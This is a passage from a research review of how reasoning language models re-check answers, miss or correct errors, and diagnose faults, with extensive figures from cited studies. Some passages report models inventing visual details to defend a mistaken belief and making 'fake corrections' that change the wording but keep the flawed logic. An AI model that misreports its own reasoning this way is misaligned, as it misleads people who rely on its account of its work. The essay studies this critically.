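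The averages also combine very different results. For Qwen3-8B, the net figure is 2% on AIME 2024, 9% on AIME 2025, 14% on AMC (another American competition), 28% on OlympiadBench and 67% on MATH-500. The last two figures may be too high because many answers on those benchmarks are expressions, which are easier to extract in the wrong form than AIME's whole numbers. An extraction error would make a correct first answer look wrong and its later restatement look like a repair. On MATH-500, the program marked only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers as wrong, so an extraction error rate of around 6% could account for much of the apparent improvement.

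Another of the team's experiments fits this suspicion. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Qwen then wrote its final answer in the usual way. These final answers were right more often than the extracted first answers on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, but less often on the other three tests.

Stopping early cut the number of tokens by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Re-checking therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. When the researchers let the model continue to its third candidate on problems that seemed likely to benefit, the accuracy loss shrank from 3.8 points to 2.9 and the token saving fell to 24.5%.

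### How many checks are unnecessary

Checks of intermediate results also mostly confirm them. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in four reasoning models' traces on mathematics problems. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps re-checked an earlier result instead of reconsidering the approach, and about 85% to 95% of those re-checks found no error.

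Long and colleagues conclude that models check too much. But if only 5% of the results a model checks are wrong, even a perfect checker would confirm the other 95%. Their labels also don't distinguish confirming a right result from confirming a wrong one, so a check that misses a mistake counts as "unnecessary" rather than ineffective.

Better evidence that re-checks are wasteful comes from removing them. When the model begins a re-check, Long and colleagues' system looks up similar checks from the model's earlier traces. If those rarely found an error, the system inserts a short prompt to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with similar accuracy.

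Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used an even simpler rule. They found that models tend to give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection only affirms earlier work, so they blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low. This shortened responses by 8.4% to 18.7% in five models and hardly changed accuracy. In *Oops, Wait*, by contrast, blocking "wait" and several similar words regardless of their probability lowered accuracy. The low-probability "waits" may therefore be the ones models can do without, though the two experiments blocked different words.

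In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people with postgraduate degrees label DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 traces by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning that they didn't lead to the right answer. The other 32.2% didn't necessarily correct a mistake. These rates aren't typical, because He and colleagues selected traces that were likely to contain errors, and hardly any reflection can lead to the right answer in a trace that ends with a wrong one.

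### Whether later solutions do harm

Instead of just restating an answer, a model may solve the whole problem again. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that these later solutions often do more harm than good. They compared first and later solutions by five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA, and left out the cases where both were right. In the remaining cases:

- 75.4% to 82.8% went from one wrong solution to another
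- 13.0% to 21.2% went from right to wrong
- 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right

When the first solution was wrong, 92% to 99% of later solutions were wrong too. The paper puts the chance that a later solution fails to correct a wrong first one at 75.4% to 82.8%, but those percentages also count cases where the first solution was right. The right-to-wrong figures don't measure how often a wrong solution follows a right first one, because they leave out cases where both were right.

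Even so, later solutions went from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the ratio was nearly three to one. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that the same model gained 2.9 points on the same test after its first answer. One possible explanation is that a model can write a wrong later solution without adopting it as its final answer.

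Jiang, Dong and colleagues' results support that explanation. When they stopped the traces once the answer had settled, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points across seven models and five tests. If the bad later solutions usually determined the final answer, removing them should have helped more. However, some of the AIME scores in this comparison are impossible with the paper's stated three runs of 30 problems, so the comparison may have used a different number of runs. The evidence so far suggests that later solutions are mostly wasteful, not that they ruin many right answers.

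### How a check comes to confirm an error

One of Liu and colleagues' illustrations of needless re-checking appears to be a real example of a check that confirms a mistake. The problem asks how many ways three mathematics books and five English books can be arranged on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The model considers treating each subject as a block but returns to an earlier approach. It notes that the mathematics books can start in six positions, calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and writes "Yes, that's correct."

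The multiplication is correct, but the answer should be 1,440. Only two of the six positions keep the English books together, so the calculation should be 2 × 3! × 5!. Repeating the multiplication can't reveal this error, but trying the method on a smaller case could. With one mathematics book and two English books, the method gives 3 × 1! × 2! = 6 arrangements, but only four keep the English books together.

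A check can fail in several ways, which the following invented examples illustrate.

A re-check can repeat the original calculation, including its error. Suppose a model is asked how many seats there are in a theatre with 23 rows of 18. It calculates 20 × 18 = 360 and 3 × 18 = 34 (it should be 54), and adds them to get 394. It then checks the answer by calculating the same two products and makes the same mistake. An independent check would use different products, such as 23 × 20 = 460 and 23 × 2 = 46, and subtract to get 414.

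Re-checking an answer can repeat the misreading that produced it. Suppose a shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. A model takes £40 as the price before the discount and answers £32, then confirms that 20% of 40 is 8 and that 40 − 8 is 32. An independent check would put £32 back into the original question. A £32 shirt with 20% off costs £25.60, not £40, so the answer is wrong, and the correct price is £50.

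**A re-check can miss an error by testing only a condition that the wrong answer also meets.** Suppose a question asks for a two-digit number whose digits add up to 9 and which is 27 more than the number formed by reversing its digits. A model answers 54 and confirms that 5 + 4 = 9. Testing the second condition would expose the error, since 54 − 45 is only 9. The right answer, 63, meets both conditions.

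How much a check should raise our confidence depends on how often wrong answers pass it. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right and that right answers always pass. If wrong answers pass 90% of the time, an answer that passes is 82% likely to be right, so the check has barely helped. If wrong answers pass only 10% of the time, an answer that passes is 98% likely to be right. Repeating the check doesn't help if the same wrong answers pass every time.

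Errors of understanding, such as misreading the problem, made up 15.7% of the errors in a sample of DeltaBench's mathematics traces, about as many as calculation errors (15.4%). He et al. also asked models to find the errors in the traces. Most did best on calculation errors and worst on errors of strategy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. We would expect this if a model's checks share the weaknesses of its original reasoning, but R1's errors may also have been harder to find.

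A check can also fix a consequence of an error without fixing its source. Jiang, Dong and colleagues used language models to group the errors in each trace into trees, in which a "root" error leads to others (the "forest of errors" in the paper's title). When they corrected only the later errors, the root kept producing new ones. When they corrected the root, new errors appeared much more slowly, even if the root had led to other errors before it was corrected.

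### Reasoning that protects an early mistake

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied all 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B in one run of *TuringSpace*, a set of 125 visual puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the mistaken belief behind each failure and labelled how the failing model dealt with it. One of the researchers reviewed 50 of the attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels.

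In 68% of the failures, the mistaken belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4% of the failures but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, or most of it, and in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. In one puzzle, the model correctly calculated where a falling block would land but still submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

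These models clearly had doubts. But Ding and colleagues examined only failed attempts, so the 7.5% leaves out any attempt in which a model corrected its belief and solved the puzzle. The three models made 375 attempts in that run, and 82 succeeded. Even if every success had begun with a mistaken belief that the model then corrected, the models would have given up their mistaken beliefs in only about 28% of attempts.

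In 74% of the failures, the model also reported a detail that supported its mistaken belief but wasn't in the screenshot. The share was 86% in the 36 attempts where the model worked out the correct solution but rejected it, compared with 55% in the 31 attempts where it never questioned its belief. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model uses long reasoning to defend the mistaken belief instead of checking it. That is a fair description of many of these traces, but longer traces also have more room for invented details, and the comparison doesn't establish that those details caused the model to keep its belief.

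New information from outside sometimes helped. Almost all the models that switched to the correct belief did so only when the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. But a new screenshot doesn't help if the model misreads that one too. On puzzles that showed the result of every action, perception errors caused 85 of the 129 failures by the top three models (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5).

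Mistakes may also become harder to correct as more reasoning depends on them. Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted prompts signalling an error into Qwen3-8B's traces and recorded how the model handled mistakes from the first fifth of the trace. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it refused to correct the mistake 31.1% of the time and made a "fake correction" 64.2% of the time, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic, which leaves under 5% for real corrections. The later prompts were also further from the mistake, which may have made it harder to find.

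### What models learn from traces full of re-checks

Training on traces with more re-checking produces better models, which is odd if re-checking rarely fixes answers. Kang and colleagues investigated this with traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They built six datasets by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write the final response. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset. Every dataset contained 28 million tokens, so those with longer traces covered fewer problems.

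Training on Qwen3-8B traces cut after the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised average accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for only 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens after their first answers. The split was less extreme with DeepSeek-R1 traces, where better first answers contributed 2.65 points and later reflection 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the re-checks expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it solve new problems on the first attempt.

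All these traces ended in the right answer, and many of their re-checks confirmed it, so they may have contained few corrections for a model to learn from. The researchers therefore ran another experiment on about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace that corrected a wrong candidate answer and one that only confirmed right answers. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from none to all.

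Training on corrective traces made no consistent difference to how often the models corrected a wrong answer. When the Llama model gave a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right 5.0% of the time after training without corrective traces and 5.3% of the time after training only on them. For the Qwen model, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on a whole corrective trace also teaches the model to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction.

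Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. SCoRe's bonus for revisions that improve on the first attempt was meant to address this weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning.

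## Errors planted in the trace and errors attributed to someone else

To count the mistakes a model misses, researchers have to know where they are, and finding them in a trace of thousands of words takes a lot of expert time. Many researchers therefore plant errors themselves. In the pencil problem, they could write "17 × 4 = 58" into the trace, let the model continue and record whether it corrects the number. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used planted errors to test how well people find mistakes in traces, because natural errors are hard to control. The researchers made 42 traces, each with exactly one intended mistake, and checked them by hand.

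Planting errors in traces makes it easy to count how many a model misses. To count false alarms, researchers also need matching traces without the error, like the ones Kou and colleagues used. Every trace in the main experiments below contains an error, so anything that makes a model more likely to change its answer can look like an improvement.

### The same error in the model's response and in a user's message

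Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models leave errors alone because they can't correct them or because something about the situation stops them from trying. The benchmark has three levels:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" answered with 3
- 1,313 GSM8K problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution
- 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine mistakes from another language model's solutions

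In one condition, the error appeared in the model's own response, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words appeared in the user's message, and the model replied. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 non-reasoning models in each condition.

| Errors | In the model's response | In the user's message | In the model's response, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
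| GSM8K | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average across models was 64.5%, which isn't the share of errors they missed. On GSM8K, they failed to recover from about 82% of the errors in their own responses and 12% of those in users' messages. Results also varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own responses, while Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off corrected 0.4%.

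Tsui concludes that the models have the knowledge to correct these errors but don't use it. Their high scores on users' errors support the claim that they have the knowledge. But the two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as in who seems to have made it, and Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop when its own response already contains an answer, as it does in Tsui's example after "The answer is 3."

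Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These words may prompt the model to re-examine its answer, but they also keep it from ending the response. Because every response contained an error, the experiment doesn't show how many right answers "Wait" would have made wrong. In the earlier experiment by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, "Are you sure?" also led Llama 3 8B to correct more wrong answers, but the model abandoned many more right ones.

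Some evidence suggests that the role itself matters. Tsui took the average difference between a model's hidden states after an error in its own response and after the same error in a user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states towards those for user messages raised its accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with at most 2.8% for a random direction. The same shift raised accuracy on the harder problems from 2.0% to 13.4%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

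Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better on errors in their own responses than on users' errors. DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 90.8% accuracy after errors in its own responses, and the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3-0324 averaged 56.7%. But adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3-0324's accuracy to 90.2%. Tsui attributes the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models partly to their training data, since words such as "wait" are far more common in reasoning traces than in ordinary training examples.

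A model with a small blind spot can still fail to correct many errors. On the harder problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output reached the right answer 48.9% of the time after errors in its own response and 49.1% after errors in the user's message, a blind spot of only 0.5%. On the trivial questions, the same model scored 46.2% after its own errors and 90.6% after the user's, so reasoning training had not removed the gap entirely.

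### The same claim under different labels

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to isolate the effect of the label. They studied models set up as agents, which receive their own earlier reasoning, users' messages, tool outputs and stored memories as separately labelled text. The researchers planted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's reasoning and kept only the tasks where the model didn't correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to check its reasoning.

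In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, the researchers also repeated it word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. Another language model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table covers seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 tasks in each. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's baseline rates and gains.

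| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated as user's message | Repeated as tool output | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
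| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label raised the rate significantly, and the most effective label in each raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, since repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%.

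Chen, Su and colleagues explain the results by what they call addressability, a model's ability to treat a claim as a separate object it can name and reject. Training gives models a lot of practice responding to material from users and tools, but little responding to a particular sentence in their own reasoning. When asked to audit that reasoning, they therefore tend to solve the problem again without mentioning the mistake. General warnings also helped little. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim in only 3.3% of cases.

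The final answers support this account, but the label mainly changed whether the models pointed out the error, not whether they got the right answer. With the claim only in their own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B already answered 76.7% and 70.0% of the arithmetic problems correctly. With the memory label, they answered 80.0% and 56.7% correctly, and neither change was statistically significant.

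It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the role and how much from the wording of the label. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 30.0% of the time when it appeared in a system message under a meaningless tag. That is no higher than the 33.3% for plain brackets and far below the 70.0% for "memory". The model may treat a claim labeled "memory" as a stored fact it should check.

Reasoning models again had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time under every label, though with only 10 to 13 tests per label. The improvement for gpt-oss-20b wasn't significant, but Qwen3-30B improved by 30 points with the memory label, so reasoning training doesn't always remove the effect. These rates don't estimate how often models miss errors in general, because the researchers selected tasks where the model had missed the error at first. They also didn't relabel correct claims in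 these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the labels made models reject correct claims more often too.

### Right answers after uncorrected errors

Models can silently recover from an error even after a long reasoning trace has built on it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a reasoning trace for each problem and end it with an arithmetic mistake. A reasoning model continued the trace and then wrote its final answer. The researchers graded the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

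In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted step is 3 + 4 = 6, and the model's trace ends with a total of $20. In its final answer, the model writes 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the correct total of $18. It never mentions the earlier mistake, so there is no stated diagnosis to assess.

Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, often reached a wrong conclusion in the trace but gave the right final answer. This happened in 55% to 78% of responses on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the trace itself recovered in under 6% of responses.

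Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace much more often, on 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and 81.9% of the MATH-500 problems. It recovered silently on another 20.1% of the GSM8K problems. For MATH-500, the paper gives the silent recovery rate as 10.8% in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix.

Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect and correct errors. A simpler explanation is that the model redoes the sum when it writes the answer. Almost any model can add 3 and 4, so it could write 7 without having detected that 6 was wrong, which would be blind re-answering of a single step.

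The researchers tried to rule out that the model ignores its trace and solves the problem again. When they removed the question and left only the faulty trace, the R1-trained models still recovered silently on 41% to 67% of the GSM8K problems. But the trace in their example still contains "3 + 4", the 16 eggs and the $2 price, which is enough to redo the calculation. When they ended the trace right after the planted mistake, Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 80.5% of the time. Its longer trace may therefore have done more to preserve the error than to correct it.

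Phan and colleagues averaged hidden states over right answers that followed a faulty trace and over right answers that followed a correct one, and took the difference as a "critique" direction. The words most closely associated with this direction included "Wait" and "however" in the 32-billion-parameter model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

Pushing the hidden states in this direction changed how well the models recovered. On the GSM8K problems with planted errors, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, while pushing the other way lowered it to just above 50%. The models also became about 5 points better at locating errors in other models' solutions to hard mathematics problems. However, Qwen3-4B became somewhat worse at recognising solutions without errors, a decline that Phan and colleagues consider small. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reporting mistakes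 more often.

On ordinary problems without planted errors, the gains from steering were mostly small, and the two largest are hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B rose from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, but that is only two more problems solved out of 30, and steering in the opposite direction also raised its score, to 50.0%. The same model rose from 57.7% to 62.9% on GSM8K, but the paper elsewhere reports that it scores about 96% on that test without steering.

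### Whether planted errors resemble a model's own

A standard language model's next word depends only on the text so far. The model keeps no separate record of which words it wrote, so in an otherwise identical trace, a planted "58" has the same effect as a "58" the model produced itself. Planted errors differ from natural ones in what the errors are and where they occur.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model does 1,000 multiplications. It gives a particular wrong result a 1% probability in 900 of them and a 60% probability in the other 100, so on average it makes 9 mistakes in the first group and 60 in the second. Suppose it then notices every wrong result it gave a 1% probability and none it gave 60%. It catches 9 of its own 69 mistakes, or 13%. If researchers plant the wrong result in all 1,000 multiplications, it catches 900, or 90%. The model is equally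 good at checking in both cases, but most of the planted errors are ones it would rarely make itself.

The results so far fit this pattern. Phan and colleagues also examined traces without planted errors. When one of the R1-trained models reached a wrong conclusion on its own on GSM8K, it gave the right final answer only about 7% to 11% of the time, calculated from the paper's figures. With planted errors, the rate was at least 55% for all three models. But natural errors are more common on problems the model finds difficult, so part of the gap is due to the difficulty of the problems, not the kind of error.

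The models Tsui tested also rarely corrected their own mistakes, even when those mistakes appeared in a user's message. In the main tests, which used mathematical and factual errors from three small models, they corrected 4.3% to 10.8%. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted GSM8K errors in users' messages and 57.6% of the other model's genuine errors, but only 6.4% of its own mathematical errors.

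Problem difficulty also explains some of this. When Tsui left out the two hardest sources of problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score on its own errors doubled to 12.5%. The natural errors also came from finished solutions, so they exclude any mistakes that a model noticed and fixed while writing. Tsui treats the low rates as a minimum estimate of how many uncorrected errors the models knew enough to fix. Given these rates, changing the label would probably not be enough to get most of these errors corrected.

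In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used errors closer to natural ones. They took complete wrong traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, inserted them into the reasoning of five larger models of the same kind (7 to 70 billion parameters), and let those models continue. Accuracy fell far below what the models achieved on the same questions from scratch, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy, but to at most about half the from-scratch level.

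In these traces, a model develops a faulty argument, reaches a wrong answer and sometimes confirms it. This may be closer to how reasoning models fail in practice, but it is hard to tell whether the original mistake or the long argument built on it prevented recovery. The errors also came from a weaker model, so the larger models might not have made them.

The same experiment shows that recognising a problem isn't enough to recover from it. The larger models almost always recognised a trace about an unrelated question as irrelevant when the researchers showed it to them, but they often continued with it when it appeared in their own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after it received the first tenth of an irrelevant trace. In 29 of them, the model stopped to re-evaluate its reasoning at least once but only checked details within the wrong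 problem.

Making planted errors more realistic is difficult. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) slightly changed a number or replaced an operation with its opposite to imitate mistakes seen in a model's own work. This matches the type of mistake, but not necessarily where the model tends to make it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found a related problem in training. Models learned to reliably correct planted errors but not their own, even though the planted errors covered the range of real ones.

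The wording around the error can also affect the result. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own traces at fixed points and found that changing only the style can make recovery harder. When GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 writes the faulty passage, the model being tested may therefore be reacting partly to the unfamiliar style.

Researchers could avoid several of these problems by collecting errors from the model itself. In the pencil problem, they would sample many attempts and keep those in which the model wrote 58. They would then copy each trace up to that point, change only the 58 to 68 in the copy, and have the model continue from both versions many times. The errors would be ones the model actually makes, as often as it makes them, and the corrected copies would show how often it doubts the same step when the step is right.

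## Whether the stated diagnosis names the real fault

When a model revises its answer, it often writes what was wrong with its earlier reasoning. This diagnosis may show that the model found its mistake rather than blindly answering again, but a model can also write a plausible diagnosis of a fault that isn't there.

### Three tests of a diagnosis

Suppose a baker fills 15 trays with 12 muffins each and gives away 2 trays. How many muffins are left? In this invented example, a model writes:

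1. 15 × 12 = 180 muffins.
2. She gives away 2, so 180 − 2 = 178 are left.
3. Wait, I made an arithmetic mistake in the subtraction. Let me recalculate.
4. 15 − 2 = 13, and 13 × 12 = 156. The answer is 156.

The final answer is right, but the subtraction was also right. In line 2 the model misread "2 trays" as 2 muffins. In line 4 it read the question correctly but didn't mention that its reading had changed.

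A diagnosis should pass three tests:

- **Location:** it points to the step that went wrong. This one does, because the misreading enters in line 2.
- **Kind:** it names the right kind of fault. This one doesn't, because it blames arithmetic for a misreading.
- **Repair:** fixing only the named fault, and leaving everything else alone, gives the right answer. Here it doesn't, because 180 − 2 is still 178. Changing 2 muffins to 2 trays, or 24 muffins, does give 156.

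The repair test should use a calculator rather than the model, because the model might solve the whole problem again. A correct diagnosis can also fail the test if the trace contains a second, unrelated mistake.

In the pencil problem, the model's claim that 17 × 4 should be 68 passes all three tests. The tests can't settle its claim about the carried 1, which the written working doesn't show.

The first two tests are hard to apply even for experts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had six annotators mark errors in 18 physics solutions by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. About three-quarters of their error-type labels fell into two categories, so the researchers dropped error type from the main study. Errors are easier to locate when a model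 predicts what a program will do, because researchers can run the program and see where the model's reasoning trace departs from it. For this task, *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) uses separate labels for where the reasoning first failed and why it went wrong as a whole.

### Why a right answer doesn't vindicate the diagnosis

A diagnosis can be right or wrong, and so can the answer that follows it.

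| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis right** | "I subtracted 2 muffins, not 2 trays." 180 − 24 = 156 | The same diagnosis, followed by 180 − 24 = 166 |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | "I subtracted wrongly." The model starts again and gets 156 | "I subtracted wrongly." 180 − 2 = 178 again |

A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a right answer because it prompts another attempt. Suppose half of a model's diagnoses are right, and that it reaches the right answer after 90% of the right diagnoses and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 60% of the successful revisions follow a right diagnosis, compared with 50% of all revisions, so a right answer is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

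*MemDoctor* (2026) reports that a model can correct its answer without locating the fault behind the error, as well as the reverse. The experiment introduced errors into the stored memories of AI agents at known stages. The model then tried to say which stage had failed and answered again, for up to five rounds. From the second round on, its only feedback was that its earlier answers were wrong. When the memory left something out, the model located the fault 68% of the time but recovered the right answer 30% of the time. When the memory distorted something, the model located the fault 57% of the time and recovered the right answer 67% of the time, so in at least 10% of these cases it got the right answer without locating the fault.

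The diagnoses also changed as the failures continued. Before receiving any feedback, the model marked a third of its wrong answers as correct. In rounds two to four, it attributed the failure to the answering step about 60% of the time. Writing the memory became the most common diagnosis only in the fifth round. The model may have been working backwards by elimination, but the change could also have occurred because the later rounds contain only the cases it hadn't yet solved.

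### Detection, location and correction in three older models

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Yin Li, January 2026), which measured error detection and correction separately, also tested whether models did better when given their own judgment of where the error was. Three conventional models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, a set Li calls GSM8K-Complex, and then worked on their wrong solutions. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, were already old when the paper came out.

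| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own location hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

The hint was the step that the model itself had identified as wrong. This hint lowered the correction rate by about two-fifths for GPT-3.5 and by more than half for Claude. DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, which could easily be chance, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models.

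The models may often have pointed to the wrong step and then tried to repair something that wasn't broken, but the paper doesn't report how often the locations were right. A hint might also discourage a model from starting again, even when the location is right. Wrong hints are the more likely explanation, because the true location helped PaLM 2 in Tyen and colleagues' experiment.

Li suggests that Claude may correct errors "accidentally" by solving the problem again. Claude's results over several rounds fit this idea fairly well. If it had an independent 29.1% chance of correcting an error in each round, it would correct 64% of its errors within three rounds, close to the 61% it achieved. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 61%, compared with an actual 68%. The calculation fails for DeepSeek-Chat, predicting 42% when the model corrected only 20%.

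Still, the experiment doesn't show that the models were solving the problems again instead of repairing their earlier solutions. Li asked for a verdict on a solution in the detection prompt, but told the model to check each step of its own previous work in the correction prompt. Claude may have found errors under the second prompt that it missed under the first. Blind re-answering would produce Claude's 29.1% repair rate if Claude also changed about 12% of its right answers to wrong ones, but Li tested revision only on wrong answers.

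Li also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. As evidence, Li reports that GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat. But each model classified its own errors, so these labels are also stated diagnoses, and nobody checked them. If GPT-3.5 tends to label misreadings as calculation mistakes, the real difference could be smaller.

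### How much an accurate diagnosis helps

Accurate information about the type of error seems to be useful. *MMErroR* (2026) used 200 questions, each with a faulty chain of reasoning, to test models that process images. Showing the models the faulty reasoning barely helped, marking the wrong step helped a little, and naming the type of error helped most.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) makes a similar comparison on AIME 2026 problems. Several models reviewed the traces of another model, which then tried again. One version of the feedback gave only the locations of the defects, and the other also described each defect and its severity. The paper reports that the added information helped beyond the locations alone. But a description of a mistake can contain its correction ("this should be 2 trays"), so the fuller feedback may have given the model some of the corrections.

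In both experiments, the diagnosis came from outside the model, so the results show what a good diagnosis could contribute, but not that models diagnose their own work well.

### Faults without a false equation

Some faults are hard to diagnose because every line of the working looks correct. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) used a program to check the equations in GSM8K solutions by Llama 2 7B, a weak 2023 model that solved 27.8% of the test questions. The program found a false equation in only 32.9% of the model's failures. In an analysis of 1,068 failures, the two most common kinds were a wrong plan carried out correctly (23.8%) and a misread question (23.7%).

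One of the failures is on the ducks problem from the previous section, where a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Llama 2 wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but the right answer is $18.

Anyone who compares the working with the question can see this fault, because there is no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. Checking the arithmetic can't reveal it and may lead a model to blame a correct calculation, as in the muffin problem. Hegde's detector, which combined equation checks with other features of the text, flagged 12% of the traces with a wrong plan and 18.3% of the correct traces, so it was worse than chance at detecting these failures.

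Hegde had more success with a test that uses evidence from outside the trace. The test changes a number in the question, calculates what the trace's method would now give, and compares this with the model's answer to the new question. In one case, when the price of an egg rose to $5, the method gave $205 but the model answered $450. The two results disagreed for 81.4% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also for 45.5% of the correct traces. A model that misreads both questions in the same way would still pass.

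Knowing the kind of fault helped the model repair only slightly more failures. A rule-based program diagnosed each failure, and the model tried again with examples chosen to suit the diagnosis. It repaired 18.5% of the failures, compared with 15.1% without a diagnosis. Hegde points out that about half of the false equations were in the first step, so at most 16% of the failures had a correct opening followed by a locatable false equation. For most of the others, even with a correct diagnosis, repairing the trace would mean solving the problem again.

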